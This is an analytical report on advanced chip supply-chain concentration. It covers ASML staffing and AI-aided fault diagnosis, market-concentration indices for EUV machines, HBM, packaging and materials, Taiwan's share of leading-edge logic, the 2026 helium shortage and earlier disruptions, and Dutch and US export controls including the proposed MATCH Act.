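The objection is strongest for technicians and construction workers. Electricians can move from another industry for better wages, and the Arizona unions' complaint was partly about who would get the work and at what price. Higher pay also helps companies keep experienced staff, but ASML already loses few employees. In 2025, 4.1 percent left, below its limit of 7 percent, according to ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*.

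For the most specialised work, higher pay mostly moves the shortage elsewhere. If ASML hired an optics specialist away from a supplier, the supplier might no longer be able to deliver parts that ASML needed. At the Delft conference, van Vliet and another manager said they did not mind losing technicians to other companies as long as the technicians stayed in the industry. Such moves spread knowledge between companies but don't increase the number of people who have it. Over five or ten years, however, better pay should persuade more students to enter the field.

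### What AI and automation can do

ASML has invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French AI company, and expects AI to speed up its research and help its support engineers diagnose faults. Software development is probably the easiest work to hand over to AI, since models can already do much of it. Diagnosis is also promising because EUV machines produce large amounts of sensor data, some of which may contain the patterns that experienced engineers recognise but cannot easily describe.

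If better diagnosis saved a third of each field engineer's time, the same workforce could look after 50% more machines. Even with that saving, ASML would need about two thirds more field engineers by the end of 2030 if the installed base grows as expected, unless the machines also became more reliable.

ASML should also need less labour for each machine after its new Eindhoven campus opens in 2029. The campus will use a "flow factory", which borrows methods from car and aircraft manufacturing to move work and materials through the building more efficiently.

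## Which places does advanced chip production depend on?

Most steps in advanced chipmaking take place in only a few regions, partly because experienced workers are hard to move. Western Taiwan produces most AI processors, and South Korea produces most HBM. Japanese companies supply most of the resist and mask materials for EUV. Wafer makers depend on quartz from one small town in North Carolina, and fabs depend on helium from the United States and Qatar.

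### Measuring concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. US competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the inputs to AI on this index as of July 2026. Chip-design software scores 2,030, HBM 4,174, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. Gallium, a metal used in power chips and lasers, scores 9,804 because China produces 99 percent of it.

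The gallium score is calculated by country and the others by firm, which can give very different results. The HBM score corresponds to shares of 57 percent for SK Hynix, 22 percent for Samsung and 21 percent for Micron. But SK Hynix and Samsung both make their HBM in South Korea. If Micron made all of its HBM in one other country, the score by country would be 79² + 21², or about 6,700. Samsung could partly replace production lost to a fire at SK Hynix, but a war in Korea could stop production at both firms.

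A high score also doesn't show how long a replacement would take. ASML would be harder to replace than the current gallium producers. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc plants could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces if they installed equipment to recover it.

For most materials, shortages threaten chipmakers more than higher prices do. If helium made up 0.1 percent of the cost of a wafer, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 percent to that cost. Chipmakers can therefore outbid most other buyers as long as some supply is available.

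### How much leading-edge logic comes from Taiwan?

The often-quoted figure that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips comes from BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, published in April 2021. The figure covers logic chips below 10 nm, and the report attributed the other 8 percent to South Korea.

The old figure is still in use. Akimitsu lists it among market figures for 2025 but takes it from a 2021 source. Kumar (2026) writes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of advanced chips, without saying which nodes count as advanced.

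More recent estimates cover different nodes, and some describe TSMC rather than Taiwan. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) updates BCG's figure. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) reports estimates from the market research firm TrendForce. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) collects later ones from TrendForce and from ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute. Epoch AI uses a range for TSMC in its model of chip supply.

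| Capacity counted | Year | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 nm | published 2021 | Taiwan 92% | BCG |
| Below 10 nm | 2022 | Taiwan 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 16 nm and below | 2023 | Taiwan 68% | van Gerven |
| Processes that use EUV | 2023 | Taiwan 80% | van Gerven |
| 5 nm and below | 2024–25 | TSMC 85–95% | Epoch AI |
| 16 nm and below | late 2025 | TSMC 69% | Tung |
| 6 nm and below | 2029 (forecast) | Taiwan 61% | Tung |
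| 16 nm and below | 2030 (forecast) | Taiwan 56% | Tung |

The fall from 92 to 69 percent is too large to be explained by fabs moving in that time. Samsung expanded, but the two reports may also have counted its production lines differently. Neither report gives the United States any share. Intel's best process in 2022 still counted as 10 nm, although it was comparable to TSMC's 7 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*.

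Taiwan's share is smaller still when older nodes are included. OECD's *The chip landscape* reports logic capacity below 20 nm in September 2025, with larger wafers converted to their 200 mm equivalent. Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Taiwan had 56 percent of their combined capacity, so its share of the world total must have been lower.

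AI processors use nodes of 5 nm and below. If TSMC has 90 percent of the capacity at these nodes and 90 to 95 percent of TSMC's share is in Taiwan, then Taiwan has about 81 to 86 percent. According to Tung, more than 90 percent of TSMC's total capacity was in Taiwan in late 2025, and the share was higher for advanced nodes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) shows that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC, so Taiwan's lead may have narrowed slightly since late 2025.

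Taiwan's share may be higher than 92 percent for the newest AI processors, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC, and its Arizona site isn't due to produce 3 nm chips until the second half of 2027.

The forecasts of a smaller share for Taiwan depend on new fabs opening on time. For its 2029 figure, ITRI assumes that companies will build everything they have announced, but Intel and Samsung have already delayed projects. Forecasts also change quickly. TrendForce (2025) expected Taiwan to have 58 percent of capacity at 16 nm and below in 2030, but lowered this to 56 percent within a year.

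In January 2026, Taiwan's economy ministry expected the island to keep about 85 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030. The minister said in early July that the United States was unlikely to match the company's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Two weeks later, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona (Digital Journal, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs*, 2026). Taiwan's share may therefore fall further than the ministry expected.

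Varadarajan and colleagues say a new fab can take more than five years to bring into production. Factories that make other kinds of chips could do little to help. The OECD found that 88 percent of factories for ordinary memory chips make nothing else, and logic chips need different equipment and processes. Samsung and Intel could make some of TSMC's products, but customers would first have to adapt their designs, which they usually finalise one to three years before production.

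### Packaging in Taiwan and memory in South Korea

TSMC performs about 90 percent of CoWoS packaging. At the end of 2025, all its advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan, so processors made in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan or to another company for packaging.

The score of 8,100 somewhat overstates this dependence, because CoWoS is TSMC's name for its own process. Customers who can't get enough of it are turning to SPIL, Amkor and Intel's rival technology, EMIB, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026). But SPIL is also Taiwanese, so it would help little if the whole island were cut off.

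Packaging capacity can grow much faster than fab capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TSMC is now aiming for 125,000, according to Zeng (2026). Replacing the Taiwanese packaging plants might therefore take one to two years, if their equipment suppliers and experienced staff were still available.

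South Korea's lead in HBM depends on its large memory industry. According to the OECD, its factories can process 4.58 million wafers a month for ordinary memory, as many as those of China and Japan combined. Some of these factories make DRAM that could be used in HBM, but this capacity would not help if South Korea itself were cut off.

HBM supply also depends partly on Taiwan. TSMC makes the base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of the stack, for some HBM, and Micron uses Taiwan as a main base for HBM production. Tung expects Micron's total HBM capacity to rise from about 55,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026. A blockade of Taiwan could reduce HBM supply even if every Korean fab kept running.

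### Resist, mask blanks and mask inspection in Japan

Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, make around 90 percent of the photoresist for EUV. Fabs can't stockpile it for long, because it usually expires within a year. They also tune the dose, baking and etching to a particular resist, so changing suppliers takes months of testing. Dongjin Semichem in South Korea makes some EUV resist, and Lam Research in the United States has developed a dry version. JSR also has a plant in Belgium, which would keep working if an earthquake damaged its Japanese ones.

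An EUV mask blank is a mask that has no pattern yet. A tiny flaw in its mirror coating can appear in every field the machine prints. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV blanks. A market with only two suppliers scores at least 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, however the two divide it. Hoya also makes blanks in Singapore, so an earthquake in Japan might not stop all production.

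If the supply of mask blanks stopped, fabs could keep making existing chips at least until their masks needed replacing. New designs would be delayed much sooner.

**Mask inspection.** Lasertec, based in Yokohama, is the only company that sells machines for inspecting patterned masks with EUV light. Other machines inspect masks with DUV light or electron beams, and a fab can also print a test wafer and look for a flaw that repeats in every field, but these methods are slower or miss some defects. Lasertec's installed machines would keep working for a while without the company, as ASML's would.

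### Quartz from North Carolina, helium from Qatar and the United States

Wafer makers melt silicon in a quartz crucible and pull a single crystal from it. Impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon, so the part that touches the molten silicon has to be extremely pure. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the natural quartz that is pure enough, with estimates usually between 70 and 90 percent. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp run the mines.

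A closure at Spruce Pine would not affect fabs immediately, because the supply chain has stocks of quartz, crucibles and finished wafers. Manufacturers could also make crucibles with synthetic quartz, which costs more, or find other deposits and purify that quartz further. It would be difficult to do either on a large enough scale before the stocks ran out.

Helium is harder to store. It usually travels as a liquid and gradually boils off, so a container can hold it for only about six weeks. Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks, because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with other materials. Gas companies extract it from natural gas. In 2024 the United States produced about 45 percent of the world's supply and Qatar about 35 percent, which gives a concentration index of around 3,300 by country.

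A fab that lost its Qatari helium could buy from elsewhere, recycle more and use less. Fabs can afford to outbid buyers such as party-balloon suppliers, but shipping companies would need time to move the special helium containers to other routes. Qatar is also one of Taiwan's main suppliers of natural gas, and its exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so closing the strait would threaten Taiwan's electricity as well as its helium.

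### Why the industry clusters

A stopped production line is very expensive, so chipmakers want suppliers and repair engineers nearby. Taiwan's main chip centres lie along its west coast, and an engineer can travel between them in a few hours. TSMC also has nearly 7,000 research staff in Taiwan and starts production of each new node there, so the people who developed a process can help solve its early problems.

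Fabs in a science park share the cost of utilities. A fab needs steady electricity, very pure water, wastewater treatment, and nitrogen and other gases. A gas company can supply several neighbouring fabs by pipeline from one plant, but a lone fab has to pay for its own. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, who has an interest in stressing the island's advantages, says that isolated overseas fabs have higher costs and more trouble coordinating with suppliers. Several Taiwanese chemical companies are following TSMC to Arizona, but most are moving only part of their operations, which supports Tung's claim.

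Only some suppliers benefit from moving closer to fabs. Varadarajan and colleagues found that makers of bulk gases and common acids build near fabs because their products are costly to transport and many companies know how to make them. Makers of EUV resist sell small amounts at high prices, and they worry about losing trade secrets and quality if they produce it far from their main plants. This helps explain why resist remains a Japanese speciality even though most of the fabs that use it are outside Japan.

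Large factories add to the concentration. An average factory for advanced logic can process 72,000 wafers a month, measured in the OECD's 200 mm equivalents, compared with 47,000 for mature logic. Larger factories spread the cost of equipment over more wafers, but an accident at one removes more of the world's supply.

Clustering chip production in one region makes small failures easier to repair, because spare parts and experienced people are close by, but it also makes a region-wide disaster much more damaging.

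### What could stop production in Taiwan

Taiwan is prone to earthquakes because it lies where two tectonic plates collide. Fabs anchor their equipment, and many machines stop automatically when the ground shakes, but a strong earthquake can still ruin wafers in process, break quartz parts in furnaces and knock lithography machines out of alignment. TSMC's northern and southern fabs are more than 200 km apart, so one earthquake is unlikely to cause severe damage at all of them. TSMC has lost days or weeks of output to past earthquakes, but none has destroyed a leading-edge fab.

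TSMC used about 100 million cubic metres of water in 2023, mostly in Taiwan. The island gets plenty of rain, but much of it falls between May and September and runs quickly down steep rivers to the sea. If the typhoons that normally fill the reservoirs miss Taiwan, water can run short the following spring. Farming takes roughly 70 percent of the island's water, so the government can protect the fabs by stopping irrigation, at the farmers' expense. TSMC also recycles water and buys treated wastewater. Drought is therefore more likely to raise costs than to stop production for long.

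**Electricity.** Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy and closed its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025. It now gets nearly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship. Importers have to keep at least 11 days' supply. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity, and even a short power interruption can spoil wafers.

China, which claims Taiwan, could cut off the island's gas with a blockade, turning back tankers without damaging any fab. All of Taiwan's gas terminals are on the west coast, facing China. Halving gas use would stretch an 11-day stock to 22 days, but Taiwan would lose nearly a quarter of its electricity. Once the gas ran out, solar and wind power would continue, and some power stations could keep running on coal, of which Taiwan holds more than a month's supply.

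The government could give that electricity to TSMC first. But the local plants that supply the fabs' gases and chemicals would also need power, and the grid would have to stay stable with much less generation. Aircraft might bring in resist and spare parts, which are light, but they could not replace gas tankers. A complete blockade would therefore probably reduce chip production within weeks, even if every fab were undamaged.

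### The steps compared

This table ranks the steps by their index for countries. It uses Akimitsu's values for EUV machines, gallium, CoWoS and HBM by firm, and approximate shares for the rest. For resist and mask blanks, "country" means where the company is headquartered. The replacement times are rough estimates that assume the leading place stops supplying altogether.

| Step | Leading place | Index by country | Index by firm | Time to replace | Partial substitutes |
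|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 10,000 | 10,000 | about a decade | DUV multi-patterning for some chips |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Japan | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 5 years or more | DUV or electron-beam inspection, test wafers |
| EUV mask blanks | Japan | near 10,000 | over 5,000 | 3 to 5 years | existing masks, for current chips |
| Gallium | China | 9,804 | not available | 1 to 3 years | recovery at alumina and zinc plants |
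| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | at least 8,100 | 8,100 | 1 to 2 years | Amkor, Intel's EMIB |
| EUV resist | Japan | about 8,000 | not available | 1 to 3 years | Korean resist, dry resist |
| Logic at 5 nm and below | Taiwan | about 6,600 to 7,400 | about 8,100 | 3 to 5 years or more | Samsung and Intel, after redesign |
| HBM | South Korea | about 6,700 | 4,174 | 2 to 4 years | Micron's HBM, slower memory |
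| High-purity quartz | United States | about 5,000 to 8,000 | not available | months to 2 years | synthetic quartz, other deposits |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | about 3,300 | not available | months to reroute, years for new plants | recycling, lower use |

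## What happened when the chain was disrupted before?

Chipmakers have faced several serious supply disruptions since 2019, but there is no sign that any of them cut the world's output of leading-edge chips by more than a few percent. The longest began in March 2026, when attacks shut down Ras Laffan in Qatar, which supplied about a third of the world's helium. Earlier ones included export controls, a war, a fire, a flood and two earthquakes.

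### How long a buffer lasts

Research on car manufacturing produced the rule that a disruption reduces output only if the time to recover exceeds the time to survive. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes its use at Ford. The researchers took the idea of time to recover from earlier work and added time to survive, which they calculate by removing one site from a model of the supply chain and finding how long stocks and other suppliers can meet demand.

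They needed time to survive as a second measure because suppliers were too optimistic about their recovery times. Simchi-Levi explains in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* that a supplier knows its customer won't accept a long recovery time. Time to survive depends mostly on things the customer can check for itself.

Suppose a fab uses 100 cylinders of a gas each week and buys 60 of them from a plant that has just burned down. With 480 cylinders in stock, the fab can replace the missing 60 a week for 8 weeks. If the plant reopens after 6 weeks, the fab loses no output. If the plant takes 20 weeks to reopen and nobody else can supply the gas, the fab runs at 40 percent of capacity for the last 12 weeks and loses 7.2 weeks of output.

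Using less gas greatly reduces the lost output. If recycling cuts the fab's needs to 70 cylinders a week from the start, the fab is short of only 30 a week, and its stock lasts 16 weeks. It can run at 57 percent of capacity for the last 4 weeks, so it loses 1.7 weeks of output instead of 7.2.

At Ford, 2,773 of the 4,534 sites in the study could have closed for their full recovery time without reducing the company's vehicle production, while closing 408 others would have had a very high impact. Some of the largest risks lay in parts that Ford spent little on. Helium is similar because it makes up a tiny part of the cost of a chip, but fabs can't do without it.

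In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague also used the method to forecast that the pandemic's effect on factories in the United States and Europe would peak in mid-March, when typical companies would run out of stock. Widespread shutdowns followed in March, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026).

### The helium shock of 2026

QatarEnergy, Qatar's state energy company, announced on 2 March that it had stopped producing liquefied natural gas (LNG) and related products after attacks on its sites, according to Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026). The Ras Laffan complex separates helium from natural gas as it makes LNG, so helium production stopped too. Two days later the company declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. Iranian strikes on 18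 and 19 March then caused damage that the company expected to take years to repair and that would cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent even after production resumed (Chan, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, 2026).

The spot price of helium, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose by about 50 percent at first, according to Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*, and had doubled by 21 March. But spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market. Most buyers have long-term contracts, whose prices rose later and by less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

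East Asian chipmakers looked badly exposed. South Korea bought about 65 percent of its imported helium from Qatar. Taiwan depended on Qatar even more. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Qatar provided nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's imports of rare gases, which include helium, in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

Helium that had left Qatar before the attacks kept arriving in Asia for several weeks. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, said in March that the real shortage was "a few weeks out". About 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium were stuck in the Middle East. They cost roughly $1 million each, so there were few spares elsewhere. Sameera Fazili, a former White House economic official, warned that a shortage could limit chip production and affect the supply of almost everything from cars to dishwashers.

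However, many specialists did not expect fabs to stop. Kornbluth himself pointed out that chipmakers would be among the first to get whatever helium was available. Jong-hwan Lee, a South Korean professor of semiconductor devices, thought Samsung and SK Hynix probably had several months of stock, and TSMC said it did not expect a significant impact.

### Why the fabs kept running

Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* reported that ten weeks into the war, the shock had had no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. Hutcheson was not a neutral judge, because he had predicted this in March and relied partly on chipmakers' own accounts. But a large fall in production would have been hard to hide, because it would soon have reduced sales. The clearest cost he found was at the foundry GlobalFoundries, which expected to lose about half a percentage point of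 profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026.

The shortage was also smaller than Qatar's share suggests. The world entered 2026 with a helium supply of about 184 million cubic metres a year and demand of about 170 million, according to Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*. Losing 30 percent of that supply leaves about 129 million cubic metres, 24 percent less than demand. Kornbluth expected other sources to replace more than half of the lost helium once the containers were in the right places (Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026)). If they replaced exactly half, the shortfall would be about 8 percent of demand, or 16 percent if that half includes the existing surplus.

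Chipmakers did not have to bear an equal share of this shortfall because suppliers give them and medical imaging centres priority when rationing helium, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin*. If chipmakers used a quarter of the world's helium and received all they needed, other users would have to manage with about a third less at the worst point.

Recycling also helped. Hutcheson says TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, so it needs to buy only 10 to 20 percent of what its machines consume. A stock equal to one month's consumption would last five to ten months without deliveries. Samsung also has a recycling system, and Intel and Micron get most of their helium from the United States.

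These buffers gave gas companies time to find other supplies. Three months of stock, for example, would cover the loss of 65 percent of a country's imports for about four and a half months. Customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) show that by mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

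### Helium supply by autumn 2026

Qatar's recovery has been slow and uneven. In June, a source told Reuters that the undamaged plants at Ras Laffan could reach full output within a month (gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026)). But in July QatarEnergy paused the restart after an attack on one of its tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Pakistan Today's *Qatar Pauses LNG Output Revival After Hormuz Tanker Attack* (2026). In late September QatarEnergy extended its force majeure on some LNG shipments into November and early December (The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026)).

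By 10 November, Qatar was loading about half as much LNG onto tankers as before the war, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Helium comes from the same gas, so its production has probably recovered somewhat too, but LNG loadings are only an indirect guide. In late October, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) still described Qatar's helium exports as severely curtailed.

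Other countries made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned helium exports in July. The US government added helium to its list of critical materials in October, which makes more federal financing available to producers.

There is less evidence about chip production in the autumn than in the first ten weeks. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, told Marketplace in early November that she had not heard of any company closing a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Linde, the world's largest industrial gas company, sold 15 percent more to electronics customers in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to trend.at's *Industriegase-Konzerne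 profitieren vom KI-Boom* (2026). That figure covers many gases and may partly reflect higher prices, but sales would probably not have grown this much if many fabs had been idle. In October, chipmakers also wanted more EUV machines than ASML could build.

The helium shock therefore seems to have raised costs without stopping any leading fab, although chipmakers may not have reported small losses. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, still warned that helium could hold back AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). East Asian chipmakers also now depend more on US helium, so an interruption there would be harder to absorb until Qatar recovers.

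### Earlier shortages of materials

In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. These included EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning. Japan supplied about 90 percent of South Korea's photoresist, and each licence could take up to 90 days.

Japan approved the first shipment of resist after about five weeks, and Samsung reportedly bought more from JSR's plant in Belgium. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported losing production. The controls had a more lasting effect on trade in hydrogen fluoride, because Korean companies learned to make more of it themselves. South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

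Japan delayed shipments instead of banning them, so this episode was a milder test than the 90 percent share suggests. If Japan had refused every licence for a year, South Korean fabs would have had to rely on the Belgian plant and on resist they had not yet tested.

The war in Ukraine caused a larger physical loss of supply. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines, and two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production after Russia invaded in February 2022. Neon prices rose seven- to tenfold, according to a consultant cited by Caixin, whereas helium prices doubled in 2026.

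No major chipmaker reported stopping a fab for lack of neon. Neon prices had also jumped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the industry had responded by holding more stock, finding other suppliers and developing lasers that used less gas. By 2022, ASML bought less than 20 percent of its neon from Ukraine. Chinese and South Korean companies then expanded production, and by October 2022 SK Hynix was buying about 40 percent of its neon within South Korea. Demand for chips also weakened that year, which gave new suppliers more time to increase output.

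In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the main source of high-purity quartz, and both mining companies stopped work. The storm damaged roads and power lines more than the mines and processing plants, and Sibelco restarted production after about two weeks. The Quartz Corp restarted later, and said that it kept safety stocks in several places and that its customers had their own. Wafer makers, which had plenty of unsold wafers because demand was weak, reported no shortage.

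### Fire and earthquakes

Stocks of material don't help much when a disaster damages the factory itself. Recovery then depends on how much of the factory survives and how quickly its staff can repair the rest.

In January 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin factory, which makes parts that hold wafers and masks in place, affected part of the area where ASML made wafer clamps for EUV machines. ASML shipped 54 EUV machines that year, up from 42 in 2021 and close to the 55 or so it had planned, so the fire had almost no effect on annual deliveries. But it burned only about 200 square metres of the 32,000-square-metre site. A fire that destroyed the whole factory might have held up deliveries for much longer, because few other companies can make such precise parts.

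On 3 April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, with a magnitude of 7.2 on the local scale. TSMC evacuated some fabs, but the earthquake damaged none of its EUV machines, and more than 70 percent of its equipment was running again within 10 hours. The company lost about NT$3 billion after insurance, a little under half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

A weaker earthquake did more harm on 21 January 2025. It had a magnitude of 6.4, but its centre was much closer to TSMC's large fabs in Tainan. TSMC lost about NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or 0.6 percent of its quarterly revenue. Press reports put the number of ruined wafers in the tens of thousands, which was probably no more than about 2 percent of the roughly 3.3 million wafers TSMC shipped that quarter. The company did not change its growth forecast for the year.

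In both earthquakes the buildings stayed standing, the power supply held or soon returned, and engineers could get back to work quickly.

### Disruptions that did reduce output

Some other disruptions caused larger losses. In February 2021, a winter storm overloaded the Texas power grid, and the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. The outage lasted days, but the fab took about six weeks to return to normal because engineers had to clean, restart and test its equipment. Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers, worth 300 to 400 billion won. The fab made older kinds of chips, but a complete power cut would also stop a leading-edge fab almost immediately, because it can't store enough electricity to keep running.

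In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted a cluster of hard disk drive factories on low ground. Thailand then made about 40 percent of the world's hard disk drives. World shipments fell by about 30 percent in one quarter, and the industry needed much of the following year to recover.

The floods also hurt companies whose own factories weren't flooded. Computer makers couldn't get enough drives, so they bought fewer processors, and Intel cut its quarterly revenue target by $1 billion, or about 7 percent. Ford had to stop producing one of its most profitable product lines worldwide because the floods hit one of its suppliers' suppliers, according to Simchi-Levi and colleagues.

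Hard drives are easier to make than advanced chips, and factories outside Thailand still produced more than half of the world's supply. Even so, output fell sharply because stocks ran out before the flooded factories could recover.

### Why losing ASML or Taiwan would be different

No disruption since 2019 has cut off nearly all of the world's supply of an essential input for longer than stocks could last. The helium shortage has gone on for months, but about two thirds of the world's supply came from outside Qatar. Japan's controls affected almost all of South Korea's resist, but shipments resumed within weeks.

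Replacing ASML would probably take about a decade. Until then, chipmakers could rely only on the machines they already have, which need ASML's parts and engineers. The Berlin fire did not show how long those machines could keep running without that support, because ASML's other factories and its engineers were still available.

The earthquakes are an equally poor guide to a long-term loss of Taiwan's fabs. TSMC had to repair equipment rather than build new fabs, and its experienced staff were already there. Stocks got chipmakers through the shortages of helium, neon and quartz, but replacing the fabs elsewhere would take at least three to five years, far longer than those stocks would last.

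## How do governments use the dependence, and does it deter war?

Governments can also interrupt the chip supply chain on purpose. The Netherlands and the United States have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and China has restricted exports of metals that chipmakers and their suppliers use. Some strategists think the same dependence protects Taiwan, because a war there would leave every country, including China, short of chips.

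### How a single supplier becomes a means of pressure

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a government can use a supplier as a chokepoint if other countries have no alternative and the supplier is subject to that government's laws. The Netherlands has this power over EUV because ASML ships its machines from Veldhoven.

The United States makes no EUV machines, but it can reach ASML through its own export law in three ways:

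- Foreign products need a US licence if American parts exceed a certain share of their value, normally 25 percent for China.
- The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or software.
- US citizens and residents need permission to support certain Chinese fabs, whoever employs them.

ASML makes its light sources and mask stages in the United States, so the US government could also restrict those parts directly. But American chip companies need ASML's machines too, so a threat to cut off the parts altogether would not be very credible.

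A government can use a chokepoint to deny a rival some capability or to bargain for concessions. The EUV controls are meant to deny capability, while China has used its controls on metals mostly to bargain. How soon either kind of control hurts depends on how long the target can keep operating without the restricted supply. A fab can keep using its old machines if it can't buy new ones, but it will eventually lose output if it can't get them repaired.

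### From one withheld licence to limits on DUV

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC, China's largest foundry. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but found that the machine's American content was below the 25 percent needed to do so. They lobbied the Dutch government instead. The licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it.

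The Netherlands needed no new law to withhold the licence because EUV machines were already on the export-control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The three governments later added controls on other equipment. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* summarises the Japanese list, which covers 23 categories.

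| In force from | Government | Control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for equipment going to advanced Chinese fabs, and for Americans who support those fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better |
| November 2023 | United States | US control of foreign immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm, if they are going to advanced Chinese fabs |
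| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nm |
| December 2024 | United States | Control of more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

The rules use overlay as a threshold because multi-patterning, the main substitute for EUV, depends on it.

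In November 2023 the United States dropped the 25 percent threshold for some immersion machines, but only where the exporting country had no export controls of its own on them. The Netherlands introduced its own licences ten months later, and so could again decide on those exports itself. Dutch rules also affect servicing, because spare parts, software and technical information for a controlled machine can need a licence.

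### The MATCH Act

The most important proposal in late 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. As introduced in April, the bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls, and the U.S. government could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If the allies missed the deadline, the U.S. government would have to apply its own controls to their companies' equipment, either directly or by restricting the American components inside it.

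The original bill goes further than the existing rules. It covers all immersion DUV machines, whatever their overlay. It also requires officials to refuse licences for servicing at advanced Chinese fabs and at any facility belonging to certain companies, including Huawei. Servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice. Fabs that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt. The law would expire after five years.

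In June the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed a softer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives allies a 240-day deadline and replaces automatic refusal with a presumption of refusal, which leaves officials some discretion. It requires a licence for servicing and lists DUV light sources, optics and lasers among the components officials should consider controlling. Press reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days, so it is unclear which terms would become law.

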